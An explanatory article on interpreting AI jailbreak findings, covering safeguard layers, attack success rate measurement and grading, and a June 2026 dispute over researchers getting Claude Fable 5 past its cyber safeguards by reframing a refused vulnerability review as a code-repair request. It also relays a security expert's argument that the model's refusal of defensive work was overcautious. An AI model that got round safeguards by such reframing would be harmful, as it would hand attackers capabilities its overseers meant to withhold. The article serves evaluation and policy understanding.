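# What Jailbreak Findings Show About an AI Model's Capacity for Misuse

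## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the claims a finding can support

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards. A safeguard is anything that stops the model from giving dangerous help, for instance with building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can explain some dangerous things, so developers train them to refuse certain requests and build further protections around them. Researchers regularly get past these protections when they attack them with permission, which is called red-teaming.

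A jailbreak finding usually shows that a model, given a particular prompt, did something it should have refused. It is harder to say what that implies about the model. In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, over one reported jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding narrow and said it did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

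In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that all four produced feasible plans for violent attacks, each in under 12 hours. The information "wasn't new", but the chatbots put it together in hours rather than weeks or months. Some readers will conclude that the safeguards failed on all four platforms, while others will answer that a patient person could have found all of the information anyway. Both can be right, because the first claim is about whether the safeguards worked and the second is about what someone could find without a chatbot.

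### Layers of protection

Developers combine several safeguards because they do not expect any single one to hold. In a July 2026 account of Fable 5's protections, Anthropic lists safety training, classifiers, access controls and monitoring.

In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. A safety classifier is a separate AI system, usually a smaller one, that reads the user's request or the model's answer and blocks what it judges dangerous. Access limits restrict who can use a model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but the company gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Monitoring happens after the conversation. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study and shut down jailbreaks, and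 in a 2025 safeguards report it described running more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks that the real-time ones had missed.

A request can pass one of these layers and fail at another because each works from different information. Odd wording may get the model to answer a question it normally declines, but if the answer is in plain language, a classifier that reads answers will still catch it. Or a user may get ten suspicious answers past the classifier one at a time, then lose the account when an analyst looks at all ten together. A tester who reports that "the model answered" therefore also has to say which layers were active, since success against a model with no classifier is weak evidence about the product customers use.

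A second layer of safeguards helps less when attackers can adjust a prompt until it beats both layers at once. If each layer missed one dangerous request in ten and the misses were independent, only one request in a hundred would get through both, but attackers who adapt their prompts can succeed more often. GAO encountered refusals, deleted answers and suspended accounts, and got around them with common techniques.

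Classifiers also block some requests that developers don't consider dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In a jailbreak finding, "something the model should have refused" may therefore be a dangerous act or a harmless one inside the margin. Anthropic places the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 mostly at the harmless end of this range.

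The range of requests that safeguards block also changes over time. Fable 5 launched with a very broad biology classifier, and over the following weeks Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more benign uses. An answer that required a jailbreak at launch may have been available without one by the end of the summer.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Suppose a school offers its pupils an algebra assistant that gives hints but must never give a full solution. A pupil finds a roundabout wording that produces the full solution to exercise 12. This is a narrow jailbreak (many sources say "non-universal"), which unlocks a single task or a few. If the same wording produces solutions to most of the exercises in the book, the jailbreak is universal.

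Testers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. In its 2025 report, Anthropic was most concerned about techniques that extract detailed and accurate information for most questions within a domain, such as biological weapons. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. A technique that worked on half the questions in one field and nothing else could count as universal for one tester and not for another, so the label means little without a list of the tasks tested.

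Breadth matters because most dangerous projects are long. Anthropic expected the attackers it had in mind to need dozens of queries over weeks if not months, so a jailbreak that gets an answer to only one of them would not take them far. But a narrow jailbreak can still be serious if it yields a single answer that is dangerous on its own. Anthropic's July account gives the example of a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. The company's draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows a higher rating in such a case, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

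### Capability, baseline and uplift

A model's underlying capability is what it can do without safeguards. For the school's assistant, that means how well it would solve algebra problems if nobody had told it to hold back. The direct way to measure this capability is to test an unsafeguarded model, a version without refusal training or classifiers.

Two models with similar capabilities can have very different safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a proof of concept that the non-profit FAR.AI published in early 2025, compared four models, now long out of date, on both capability and safeguards. FAR.AI had no unsafeguarded versions, so it estimated capability with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. It then tested the safeguards by rewriting the questions as requests a would-be poisoner might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o did about equally well on the chemistry questions,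 with 70–75% right, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A test of compliance alone would have made o1 look less knowledgeable than GPT-4o.

Uplift is the help the model gives beyond the baseline, which is whatever the user already has. For the pupil, the baseline is a calculator, some classmates and perhaps an answer key at the back of the book. If the key gives every final answer, a universal jailbreak of the assistant adds no answers, but it may still add the working and may save the pupil an evening. GAO's result was similar, with no new information but a large saving of time. A tester has to decide before running the test whether saved time counts as uplift.

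The baseline also changes over time, so the same model behavior can provide large uplift at one point and none later. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding it that month, when (the example assumes) no other tool could, the uplift would have been large. A model that finds it today adds nothing, because every security scanner detects it.

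Knowledge is dual use when it serves both harmful and legitimate ends. A worked solution, for example, helps both the pupil who wants to check her own attempt and the one who copies it out. Nearly everything in cybersecurity is dual use. Defenders scan their own code for flaws to fix, and intruders scan the same code for a way in. Their requests may be worded identically and differ only in who is asking and with what authorisation, which a classifier often cannot detect.

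### Four claims of rising strength

With these terms in hand, it is possible to separate four things that people say on the strength of a jailbreak:

1. The model gave this output once.
2. The technique works repeatedly.
3. The technique unlocks a whole class of dangerous tasks.
4. Attackers thereby gain help they could not get elsewhere.

A tester showing that the model gave the output once needs the full transcript and a record of the exact model and the state of its safeguards. The model's identity needs checking because when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Someone must also judge whether the output is what it appears to be and whether the developer meant to block it. People disagree about these judgments. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker announced a jailbreak, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes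 Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported Anthropic's reply that it was not a real one.

Even if the output is genuine, it does little to set the model apart from its competitors. Anthropic holds that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. It has a commercial interest in that view, but CNAS, which has no product to defend, also considers all models vulnerable in principle. If they are right, a tester who looks long enough will find a narrow jailbreak even in a well-protected model.

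Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail on one attempt and work on the next. To show that a jailbreak is repeatable, testers have to run the prompt again in fresh conversations, vary the wording, have someone else try it, and report the failures along with the successes. The share of attempts that succeed is called the attack success rate. A tester could write "we jailbroke the model" after one success in 200 tries or after 190, but the risks would be very different.

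To support a claim about a whole class of tasks, testers need a list of tasks that covers the class, drawn up before testing starts. Otherwise they will tend to report the requests that worked, even without meaning to mislead. The result also holds only for the field the list covers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, the institute's testers needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, where developers had put their effort, and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. CNAS adds that a technique may work for a single question and answer but fail in a long conversation, or when the model is carrying out a task of many steps by itself.

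The claim that attackers gain something they could not get elsewhere matters most to governments, but a transcript cannot establish it. To test the claim, testers have to give the same task to tools and models that are already available and see whether those fail where the jailbroken model succeeds. Better still, they can compare people who have the model with people who do not. They also have to check whether the jailbroken answers are correct and whom they help, since an answer that helps a beginner may give an expert nothing. Standards for such work are still in draft. In November 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI), and it is accepting them until 22 February 2027.

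The four claims do not build strictly on one another, so breadth and uplift need separate evidence. A universal jailbreak of a weak model can unlock a whole class of tasks without giving attackers anything they couldn't find with a search engine, while a narrow jailbreak of a very strong model could yield one answer that nobody could get elsewhere.

GAO's test shows convincingly that each chatbot produced a dangerous output, because GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It provides little evidence about whole classes of tasks, since each platform produced a plan for one kind of attack. Its evidence of uplift is suggestive. Turning "hours, rather than weeks or months" into a measurement would require timing a second team with the same assignment and a search engine but no chatbot.

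### Who tests safeguards

Developers run much of the testing themselves, through internal red teams and bounty programmes that pay outsiders for jailbreaks. Developers can see every layer of their own systems, but they also have a commercial interest in the results.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Department of Commerce, is the federal government's testing body. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

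The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is its British counterpart, with about eight times the budget. Developers have sometimes given it unusual access. CyberScoop reported that in 2025 OpenAI supplied it with test models stripped of all guardrails. Measuring underlying capability directly requires such models. The two government bodies also measure capability together, as they did for the Chinese model Kimi K3 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The access developers give depends on goodwill and politics. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House asked both companies in September 2026 to keep new models from the British testers until US authorities had examined them.

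Non-profits such as FAR.AI test models independently of companies and governments. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks would cost. The estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of its attacks worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no universal jailbreak of either below an estimated $14,000.

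## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was available to the general public, while the less restricted Mythos 5 went to members of Project Glasswing. Through that programme, Anthropic lets selected organisations look for flaws in their own software before attackers find them. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting such flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. By that description, Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using a very capable hacking tool, so a report that someone had bypassed them was bound to worry officials.

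Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the trouble to a contract dispute, after which the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The two sides then quarrelled over Glasswing. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, add that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Officials therefore had other reasons to restrict Anthropic's models when they received Amazon's report, so the restriction is not a reliable guide to how serious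 the government thought the jailbreak was.

### From launch to shutdown

In the days after the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 and got help that Anthropic had meant it to withhold. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. A few days before their report, Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that it was still unclear when Amazon had done so and why it had run the test.

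The finding reached the government on Thursday 11 June, but accounts differ on how. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up with White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. The sources for Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describe a more pointed message, saying that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on how its researchers had reached parts of Mythos that threaten national security. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a third version from Politico, in which the government had asked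 Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its counsel on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details.

It matters which of these is right, because a report that Fable 5 exposed Mythos is a reason to restrict one model in particular, while a warning about every leading model is not. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, but does not say what the companies told them.

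White House officials asked the NSA to help review the finding. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), the agency replied that it believed Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, and the administration acted on that reply.

The accounts of Friday 12 June also conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had talked with Anthropic for hours early that day and failed to get the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat.

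Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 p.m. in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required it to get government approval before making either model available to any user abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

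Talks at the Commerce Department the following Monday ended with the controls still in place. A person briefed on the talks told WIRED that the department was willing to find a way to bring Fable 5 back, but probably only if Anthropic fully resolved the jailbreak concerns. On 26 June the department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026) but left Fable 5 restricted. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but the government could vet the organisations that used it, whereas with Fable 5 it had to rely on classifiers to keep unvetted users from the same abilities.

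The next day, the Pentagon and the NSA still had to approve Fable 5's return, although other agencies had already judged it safe, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back online on 1 July.

### What Amazon's researchers did

Amazon has released little about its findings. The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who read the report at Anthropic's request. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic is not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

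In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and the older Opus on open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

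A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so, as Kahn points out, an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses in someone else's code. The test scripts have a similar double use, since a script may check a repair by triggering the original flaw. Anthropic may have been referring to such a script when it wrote on 30 June that Fable 5 had in one case produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, but neither account makes the connection.

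Moussouris concludes that Amazon found no bypass. She thinks the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. Defenders need to ask an AI model to repair a file, explain the repair and write a test for it, and she considers this the most valuable thing a model can do for them.

The obvious reply is that Fable 5 had just refused to look for flaws in this code, and the researchers got it to find them by asking for something else. If Anthropic meant to block the first request, the second one got around the block, however useful it is to defenders. Moussouris and the officials mostly agree about what the model did but disagree about what its safeguards should stop.

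Her account deserves weight because she read the report and knows the field. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. She is a long-standing critic of export controls on security tools and helped renegotiate an earlier set of them. The administration's view of her as a "radical Democrat", reported in Axios' *They screwed us*, has no bearing on whether she described the tests correctly.

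About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the report, so their signatures support her view of the policy but are not evidence for her description of the tests.

### The officials' case

David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI czar and now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on X on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his account, in which a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. Sacks argued that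 a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to define as anything but serious.

Parts of the case against Fable 5 are strong. Amazon is a credible accuser because it had a strong financial interest in the model's success. The NSA is well placed to judge hacking tools. Anthropic had little basis for objecting when officials believed its own warnings about Mythos.

Sacks's argument is weakest where it moves from getting past a guardrail to having Mythos. A repair request that gets past Fable 5's classifiers doesn't switch them off, so a later request to build a working attack may still fail. To support Sacks's conclusion, someone would have to show that the technique, or some extension of it, produced the kind of work that sets Mythos apart. The NSA may have shown this, but the finding WIRED reports, that the guardrails could be stripped away, is also consistent with a much smaller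 result. WIRED describes officials as believing that users could disable "some of" the guardrails, and Anthropic had conceded at launch that partial bypasses were likely.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House imposed them partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the Fable jailbreak. Nolan adds that it was unclear what evidence the suspicion was based on.

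The accounts conflict most sharply over Anthropic's response. Sacks wrote that the administration asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic initially held that the jailbreak was not a real issue and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve it.

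These versions may be closer than they sound. According to the Politico report that Nolan relays, Amodei argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. An official who wanted the model offline could easily have heard that as a refusal, while Amodei may have thought of it as the start of a technical discussion. The controls stayed on Fable 5 for more than two weeks while Anthropic worked on a fix, so if the company really had 90 minutes, a demand to fix or withdraw the model was in practice a demand to withdraw it. Anthropic could still have paused access while it worked, and a source told Axios that the government would not have imposed the controls if it had. It remains unclear whether the two sides had been talking for hours before the 1 p.m. call, because the only evidence either way comes from unnamed people with a stake in the answer.

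Accounts of the launch from Anthropic's side are not quite consistent either. The company says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. A source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government did not object.

### How Anthropic's description changed

Anthropic published one account on the night of the shutdown and another on 30 June. In the first, it described a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities", all of them relatively simple. It complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a potential narrow jailbreak. It said none of the potential jailbreaks disclosed to it had led to a harmful result, and it attributed the order to a misunderstanding.

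Anthropic had already seen written findings when it complained about verbal evidence. In the same statement, it wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the directive. Its complaint was that the government had not supplied the findings or explained what it concluded from them.

By 30 June Anthropic was describing the findings less dismissively. It wrote that Amazon's researchers had found a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It replaced "previously known, minor" flaws with "a number of software vulnerabilities" and did not comment on how serious they were. It also mentioned for the first time that the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. This was a material omission from the first statement, which mentioned only finding flaws, because showing how to exploit a flaw is a different step towards an attack.

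There are innocent explanations for why Anthropic's first statement left out the detail most favourable to the government. Anthropic wrote the statement within hours of the order, promised more details, and spent the next two weeks going through the evidence with Amazon and the government. It may also have thought the demonstration trivial, since it later reported that every model it tested could reproduce it. But the omission still mattered, because the first statement shaped the public argument.

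In both accounts, Anthropic's main conclusion was that the technique gave users nothing specific to Mythos. In the second, Anthropic also placed the behaviour in its safety margin. Its position differs from Moussouris's, although commentators often put the two on the same side. She holds that the safeguards should not have blocked the request, while Anthropic holds that they were meant to block it and failed, but that the failure did little harm.

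### The new classifier

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. An attacker who knows about the new classifier will try other techniques, and the figure does not measure how often those would work. Anthropic says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it has not published a figure for the increase.

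Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 and produce the same demonstration. If those tests are right, a user whose request the new classifier blocks may still get what Amazon's researchers got, but from Opus 4.8. The classifier would then protect against cases in which Fable 5 finds something that Opus 4.8 would miss, and Amazon's report, as Anthropic describes it, contains no such case.

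Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour and that any attempt would make the model less useful for defence. She was wrong about the first part if a fix means blocking the reported technique, but Anthropic's own admission supports the second. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most of the organisations that need AI's help will never qualify for access to Mythos. Attackers, meanwhile, can use foreign models or models they download and run themselves. She doesn't measure how much defensive work the classifier interrupts, so the size of the loss remains unknown.

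Anthropic reports that government researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, their praise covers the safeguards that the NSA believed could be stripped away. The two judgements can both be true if CAISI meant that the safeguards stop most attacks and the NSA meant that they do not stop all of them.

CAISI's own account would help here, but it is hard to find. As of December 2026, NIST's online list of the centre's work includes evaluations of several Chinese models but no entry on Fable 5's safeguards. The lifting of the controls is consistent with a favourable test, but also with a political settlement. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

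### The other jailbreak claim

Amazon's researchers and a hacker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator both announced bypasses that week. Shortly after the launch, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny described a sophisticated method involving several AI agents and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

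Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of these outputs and that the rest contained only general information already available in public sources. It accepted that the method could get the model to continue after a refusal, and called this a well-known limitation of nearly all language models. But the classifiers run separately from the model, so a user who overcomes a refusal still has to get past the classifiers.

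This is a sound account of how the layers work, but it depends on a demanding definition of a jailbreak. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Three weeks later, in its account of the Amazon report, it defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and it included a category for minor ones. Under the later definition, persuading Fable 5 not to refuse a request would probably count as a minor jailbreak. The stricter definition lets a developer say that nobody has jailbroken its model even if people have bypassed its safeguards in less dangerous ways.

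### Where each party stands on the four claims

The first of the four claims is that the model once gave an output it should have refused. Nobody disputes what Fable 5 produced for Amazon's researchers. Moussouris rejects the claim only because she thinks the model was right to help. Anthropic had accepted the claim by 30 June, though it considered the case borderline.

Anthropic seems to accept the second claim, that the technique works repeatedly, since training a classifier against a fluke would make little sense. None of the parties has published how often the technique worked before the fix.

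Sacks's conclusion depends on the third claim, that the technique unlocks a whole class of dangerous tasks. Anthropic denies it. Kahn notes that Mythos became notable for finding several flaws and chaining them into a complete attack without human help. Neither Moussouris nor Anthropic describes anything of that kind in Amazon's report. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic on this claim, although the NSA's review could contain evidence to the contrary. CAISI's praise would count against the claim if its researchers had tried to unlock a wide range of tasks and failed, but Anthropic does not say what they tried.

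The two sides make different comparisons when they dispute the fourth claim, that attackers gain help they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic, Moussouris and the signatories of the open letter compare what the bypass got out of Fable 5 with what other models can do, and find no difference. An administration official compared the models' underlying capabilities, telling Axios that other models are not national security threats because they do not surpass the bar that Mythos set. Even if the official is right, that does not establish whether Amazon's technique gave anyone access to the capabilities in question.

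## How a test decides that a safeguard has failed

None of the parties to the Fable 5 dispute has published an attack success rate for Amazon's technique. To interpret such a rate, readers would need to know how the testers arrived at it. Testers choose requests that the model should refuse, have people or software try to get the model to answer them, grade the answers, and decide what grade counts as a success. Each choice can affect the result, sometimes enough to change which of two models looks safer.

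### Choosing the requests

A success rate is an average over the requests testers choose. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports tests that the technology company Cisco ran on 15 commercial models. In long conversations, attackers succeeded in 61% of attempts in the category "murder" but in under 4% of those in "bomb threats". Cisco made only 75 and 54 attempts in these categories across all the models, so the figures are imprecise. Still, a test set with a larger share of requests about murder would have produced a higher average.

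In Cisco's single-prompt tests, profanity was one of the categories in which attacks succeeded most often. A successful profanity prompt adds as much to the overall rate as a successful prompt in a category that could lead to someone's death. Cisco also chose some prompts because they had high success rates. That is reasonable for a stress test, but it means the rates are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

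*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, started from 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven types of harm. This equal split isn't neutral either, because a defamatory answer counts as much in the overall average as help with a weapon of mass destruction.

Maple and colleagues gave eight downloadable models the same requests twice, first in plain words and then inside known jailbreaks. The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the jailbroken ones. The paper calls the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the resilience gap. A tester who skipped the plain requests would have attributed the full 18.65% to the jailbreaks, although the models gave unsafe answers at more than half that rate without them.

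The average gap describes most of the eight models poorly. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models and near zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may be robust, or they may not have understood the altered requests. Maple and colleagues also consider grading errors and the possibility that the models refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Such a model would also refuse harmless requests that look like jailbreaks, which a test containing only harmful requests would not detect.

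### Letting attackers try

In the simplest kind of test, the attacker sends one prompt and gets one answer. Cisco did this with 2,006 prompts per model. It then ran a second set of tests in which attackers could carry on after a refusal, rephrase the request or work up to it gradually. These are some of the attack success rates that Conley and Chang report, for models that now have newer successors:

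| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |

Single-prompt attacks succeeded almost equally often against Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast. When attackers could continue the conversation, Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest.

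Conley and Chang argue that multi-turn tests matter because real attackers don't give up after one refusal. This is a convincing reason to run them, but not to drop single-prompt tests. All three Amazon models in the study did much worse on single prompts than in conversation, and a tester who had only the conversations would have missed that weakness. The two sets also appear to cover different categories, so some of the gap may come from what the attackers asked for rather than the number of turns.

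Cisco's success rates also depend on how it counts attempts. Its attackers made 6,986 attempts in 1,456 conversations, and Conley and Chang calculate the rate per attempt. An attacker who fails four times and succeeds on the fifth has a success rate of 20% by this count, but still gets the answer. The rates for some models could have been much higher if Cisco had counted conversations instead.

Testers also have to record the model's settings. With reasoning mode on, Grok 4.1 Fast's safeguards failed in 43.47% of attempts in conversation, about half the rate in the table. Cisco tested the models without the content filters a company might add to a finished product, so its figures are a poor guide to a product like Fable 5.

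### Grading the answers

Someone then has to decide which answers count as successful jailbreaks. In the early 2020s, many papers on jailbreaks reported success rates close to 100%. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) found that common grading methods greatly overstated success compared with human judges. Some graders mainly checked whether the model had refused, so they counted a jailbreak even when the model agreed to help and then wrote something vague or useless. Such answers are common, partly because jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse.

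StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues built in response, uses a language model to grade answers. The grader checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. This removes most of the cases where a useless answer counted as a success, but a convincing answer can still be wrong, and a grader without expert knowledge may miss the errors.

Two years later, Maple and colleagues found that their language-model judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. This inflates the success rate, just as the older graders' leniency towards empty answers did. The resilience gap should be less distorted than the two rates used to calculate it, since errors that affect plain and jailbroken requests equally cancel out in the subtraction. But the errors may not be equal. Maple and colleagues had to exclude one of their twelve attacks from the results because of a limitation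 in the grading.

The algebra assistant from earlier, which may give hints but never a full solution, shows how much the grading rule can matter. Suppose a tester tries one jailbreak on ten exercises. Each full solution has ten steps, and an assistant without the restriction gives all ten. The jailbroken assistant refuses two exercises and gives 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 steps on the other eight.

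| What counts as a success | Transcripts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anything other than a refusal | 8 | 80% |
| At least half of the steps | 4 | 40% |
| At least three-quarters of the steps | 2 | 20% |

The tester could truthfully report any of these figures. The 80% is the hardest to defend, because it includes replies with only one or two steps, which are the hints the assistant is supposed to give. Which of the other two is better depends on the pupils. A good pupil may need only half the steps to finish the exercise, while a weak one may still be stuck after seeing nine if the missing step is the difficult one. A tester who counts steps treats them all as equally useful, and graders who count pieces of information in an answer about weapons do the same with those pieces.

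### Anthropic's threshold for a high-risk finding

A success rate doesn't show whether a jailbreak is serious enough to worry about. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are that serious when it tests the classifiers that guard its models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

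Red-teamers get eight questions in this field and try to find one jailbreak that works on all of them. Anthropic first has an unsafeguarded model answer the questions, and a language model turns those answers into a list of key information for each question. Language models then grade the red-teamers' answers against the lists. An answer succeeds if it earns at least half of the unsafeguarded model's score. If an attack succeeds on more than five of the eight questions, Anthropic calls it a high-risk vulnerability.

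Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get past the version of the classifiers built for everyday use, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. No attack reached the half-score threshold on all eight questions.

Comparing the answer with an unsafeguarded model's is better than asking whether the model refused, since a vague answer scores badly. But setting the threshold at half of the unsafeguarded model's answer is a convention. Half of a very capable model's answer may be enough for an attacker, even if half of a weak model's may be useless. A fixed percentage therefore becomes less cautious as models improve, unless testers also check what the partial answer would let someone do.

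The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends on how the term is defined. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a field. The single high-risk attack worked on at least six of the eight questions, so it seems to qualify. In their results, however, they use the term only for attacks that get answers to all eight.

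The reported rate of 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, or one in 198,000, measures how hard it was to discover a working attack, not how often that attack succeeds. The attempts include all the failed ideas that people tried before they found something. Someone who already has the attack could succeed far more often.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same measure to compare four generations of classifiers:

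| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 |
| Version for everyday use | 1 | 198,000 |

The three newer systems together did clearly better than the old one, but the ranking among them is much less certain. If the red-teamers had found a second vulnerability in the last system, its rate would have been the worst of the three.

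Anthropic also changed the test. For the last two systems, it replaced four of the eight questions and gave red-teamers the old questions and their grading lists as practice material. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Better practice material should help people find vulnerabilities, while lower rewards for partial success could discourage them from submitting an attack that answers only six questions. These changes make it hard to tell how much of the difference between systems comes from the classifiers.

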